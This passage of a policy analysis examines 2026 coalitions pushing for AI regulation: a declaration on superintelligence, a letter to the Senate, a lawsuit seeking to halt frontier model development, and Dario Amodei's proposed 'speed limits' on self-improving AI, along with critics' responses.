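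Such broad support is easier to get when signing commits people to little. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the preamble, says signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed a few months after announcing a team to build a "humanist superintelligence". He could argue that his project will meet the conditions, since the Declaration does not say who would decide whether a scientific consensus exists.

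The Declaration is also vague about the measures most likely to divide its supporters. Its requirement for outside review before development is close to requiring a licence, but it doesn't explain how a small company could afford one without help from the monopolies it opposes in another clause. No clause directly covers open-weight models. The off-switch clause, read strictly, might forbid publishing a powerful open-weight model, since its developer could not shut down every copy.

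### The letter to the Senate

A smaller group made more specific demands in a letter to the Senate's leaders and members on 16 September 2026. Twenty organisations signed it, including Consumer Reports, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. Five people signed individually, among them Alex Turner, Daniel Kokotajlo and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. The signatories cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers.

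The signatories wanted the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and they wanted mandatory audits by independent evaluators. They also asked Congress to treat federal rules as a minimum and let states set stricter ones.

By signing, the consumer and child-safety groups endorsed the view that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. They also agreed to leave extra protections for children who use chatbots off the list of minimum requirements, though the letter mentions them as deserving attention. The people who fear extinction accepted standards and audits without a pause or ban on superintelligence, which was a large concession for anyone who shares MIRI's view that superhuman AI would kill everyone by default.

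No AI company, union, church or major AI ethics institute signed the letter. The organisers may not have asked them, so their absence does not prove that they disagreed. But without their signatures, the letter is better evidence of an alliance between AI safety and consumer protection than of one between AI safety and AI ethics.

The demand about state laws protects the alliance, because an AI safety group might otherwise be tempted to accept a strong federal law on frontier models in exchange for cancelling state laws on chatbots and hiring. By signing, the group publicly committed to refusing that trade.

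### A lawsuit to stop new models

ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four non-profit organisations went much further on 12 November, asking a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

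The four organisations rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. They claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with harm that the models threaten to cause. ABC News reports that they also accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

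The case tries to stop the kind of machine that Gebru thinks companies are exaggerating, using the kind of law that she says they want to escape. Its evidence includes executives' statements about their own products, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." A consumer group that relies on such statements can hardly also dismiss them as marketing. People who fear superhuman AI had to accept a remedy that would bind only five companies and depend on a state law about unfair business.

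Only two of the plaintiffs had signed the letter to the Senate. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute also signed it but did not join the suit. They may have disagreed with a halt, doubted that the suit would succeed, or lacked the money for it. A judge seems unlikely to stop much of a very large industry without a specific law from Congress. Even so, if the case gets far enough for the companies to hand over internal documents, the results of their safety tests would be useful to both camps.

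### Amodei's offer

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would meet some of these demands. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

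The speed limit is the most novel part. A company that finished a stronger model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. It reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, which would work much like a licence. He still rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, wants AI's benefits and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

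Anthropic voluntarily promised to wait 14 days. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If AI goes through six more generations once it starts to improve itself in earnest, as he supposes, voluntary waits of 14 days would give researchers 84 more days in total. Legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would give them between a year and a year and a half, though nobody knows whether that would be enough.

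Amodei's principles would help against superhuman AI and criminals who use frontier models, but they offer much less to a job applicant rejected by a cheap hiring tool. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to this kind of quick fix. They point out that Congress never dealt with the problems in the markets that AI companies rely on for data (websites and data brokers), computing (cloud providers) and access to customers (search engines and app stores). They want a new expert agency, which could employ people from both camps.

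Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a charge that fits some parts better than others. Karpf had argued in September that Amodei wants the government to make every company adopt tests that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. But a wait before using the strongest model is hardest on the company that has it, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. The short voluntary wait suggests that Anthropic does not want to accept that disadvantage alone.

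When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Saunders recounts that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, likewise said companies were responsible for making AI safe. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and if companies agree to slow down together, they risk the kind of antitrust suit they already face.

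### Agreement or a common opponent

Sacks and Karpf both accuse Amodei of trying to shape the rules in Anthropic's favour, but Sacks wants fewer rules and Karpf wants the government to write stronger ones. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, agrees with Karpf that regulation is necessary and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

The members of the three coalitions all also want public authorities, rather than companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they name particular powers that those authorities should have. They agree on who should decide but not on what the problem is, since a teachers' union may want regulators to protect jobs from mediocre software while MIRI wants them to prevent extinction.

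Support also shrank as the demands became more specific, from 313 organisations for the Declaration to 20 for the letter and four for the lawsuit. But this is weak evidence of hidden disagreement, because a lawsuit costs far more than signing a declaration. At least one consumer group, Public Citizen, took part in all three.

A better test would be whether the allies stay together once their opponent starts to give in. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the party's leaders want to pass an AI bill. If the bill requires audits of frontier models but does nothing about hiring tools or children, AI safety groups will have to decide whether to support it anyway.

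Open-weight models may force a decision sooner. More than 50 organisations have formed the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and its steering committee includes Omidyar, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI. One of the coalition's projects is to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". If "open" includes publishing the weights, members will have to decide how capable a model can be before publishing it becomes unsafe.
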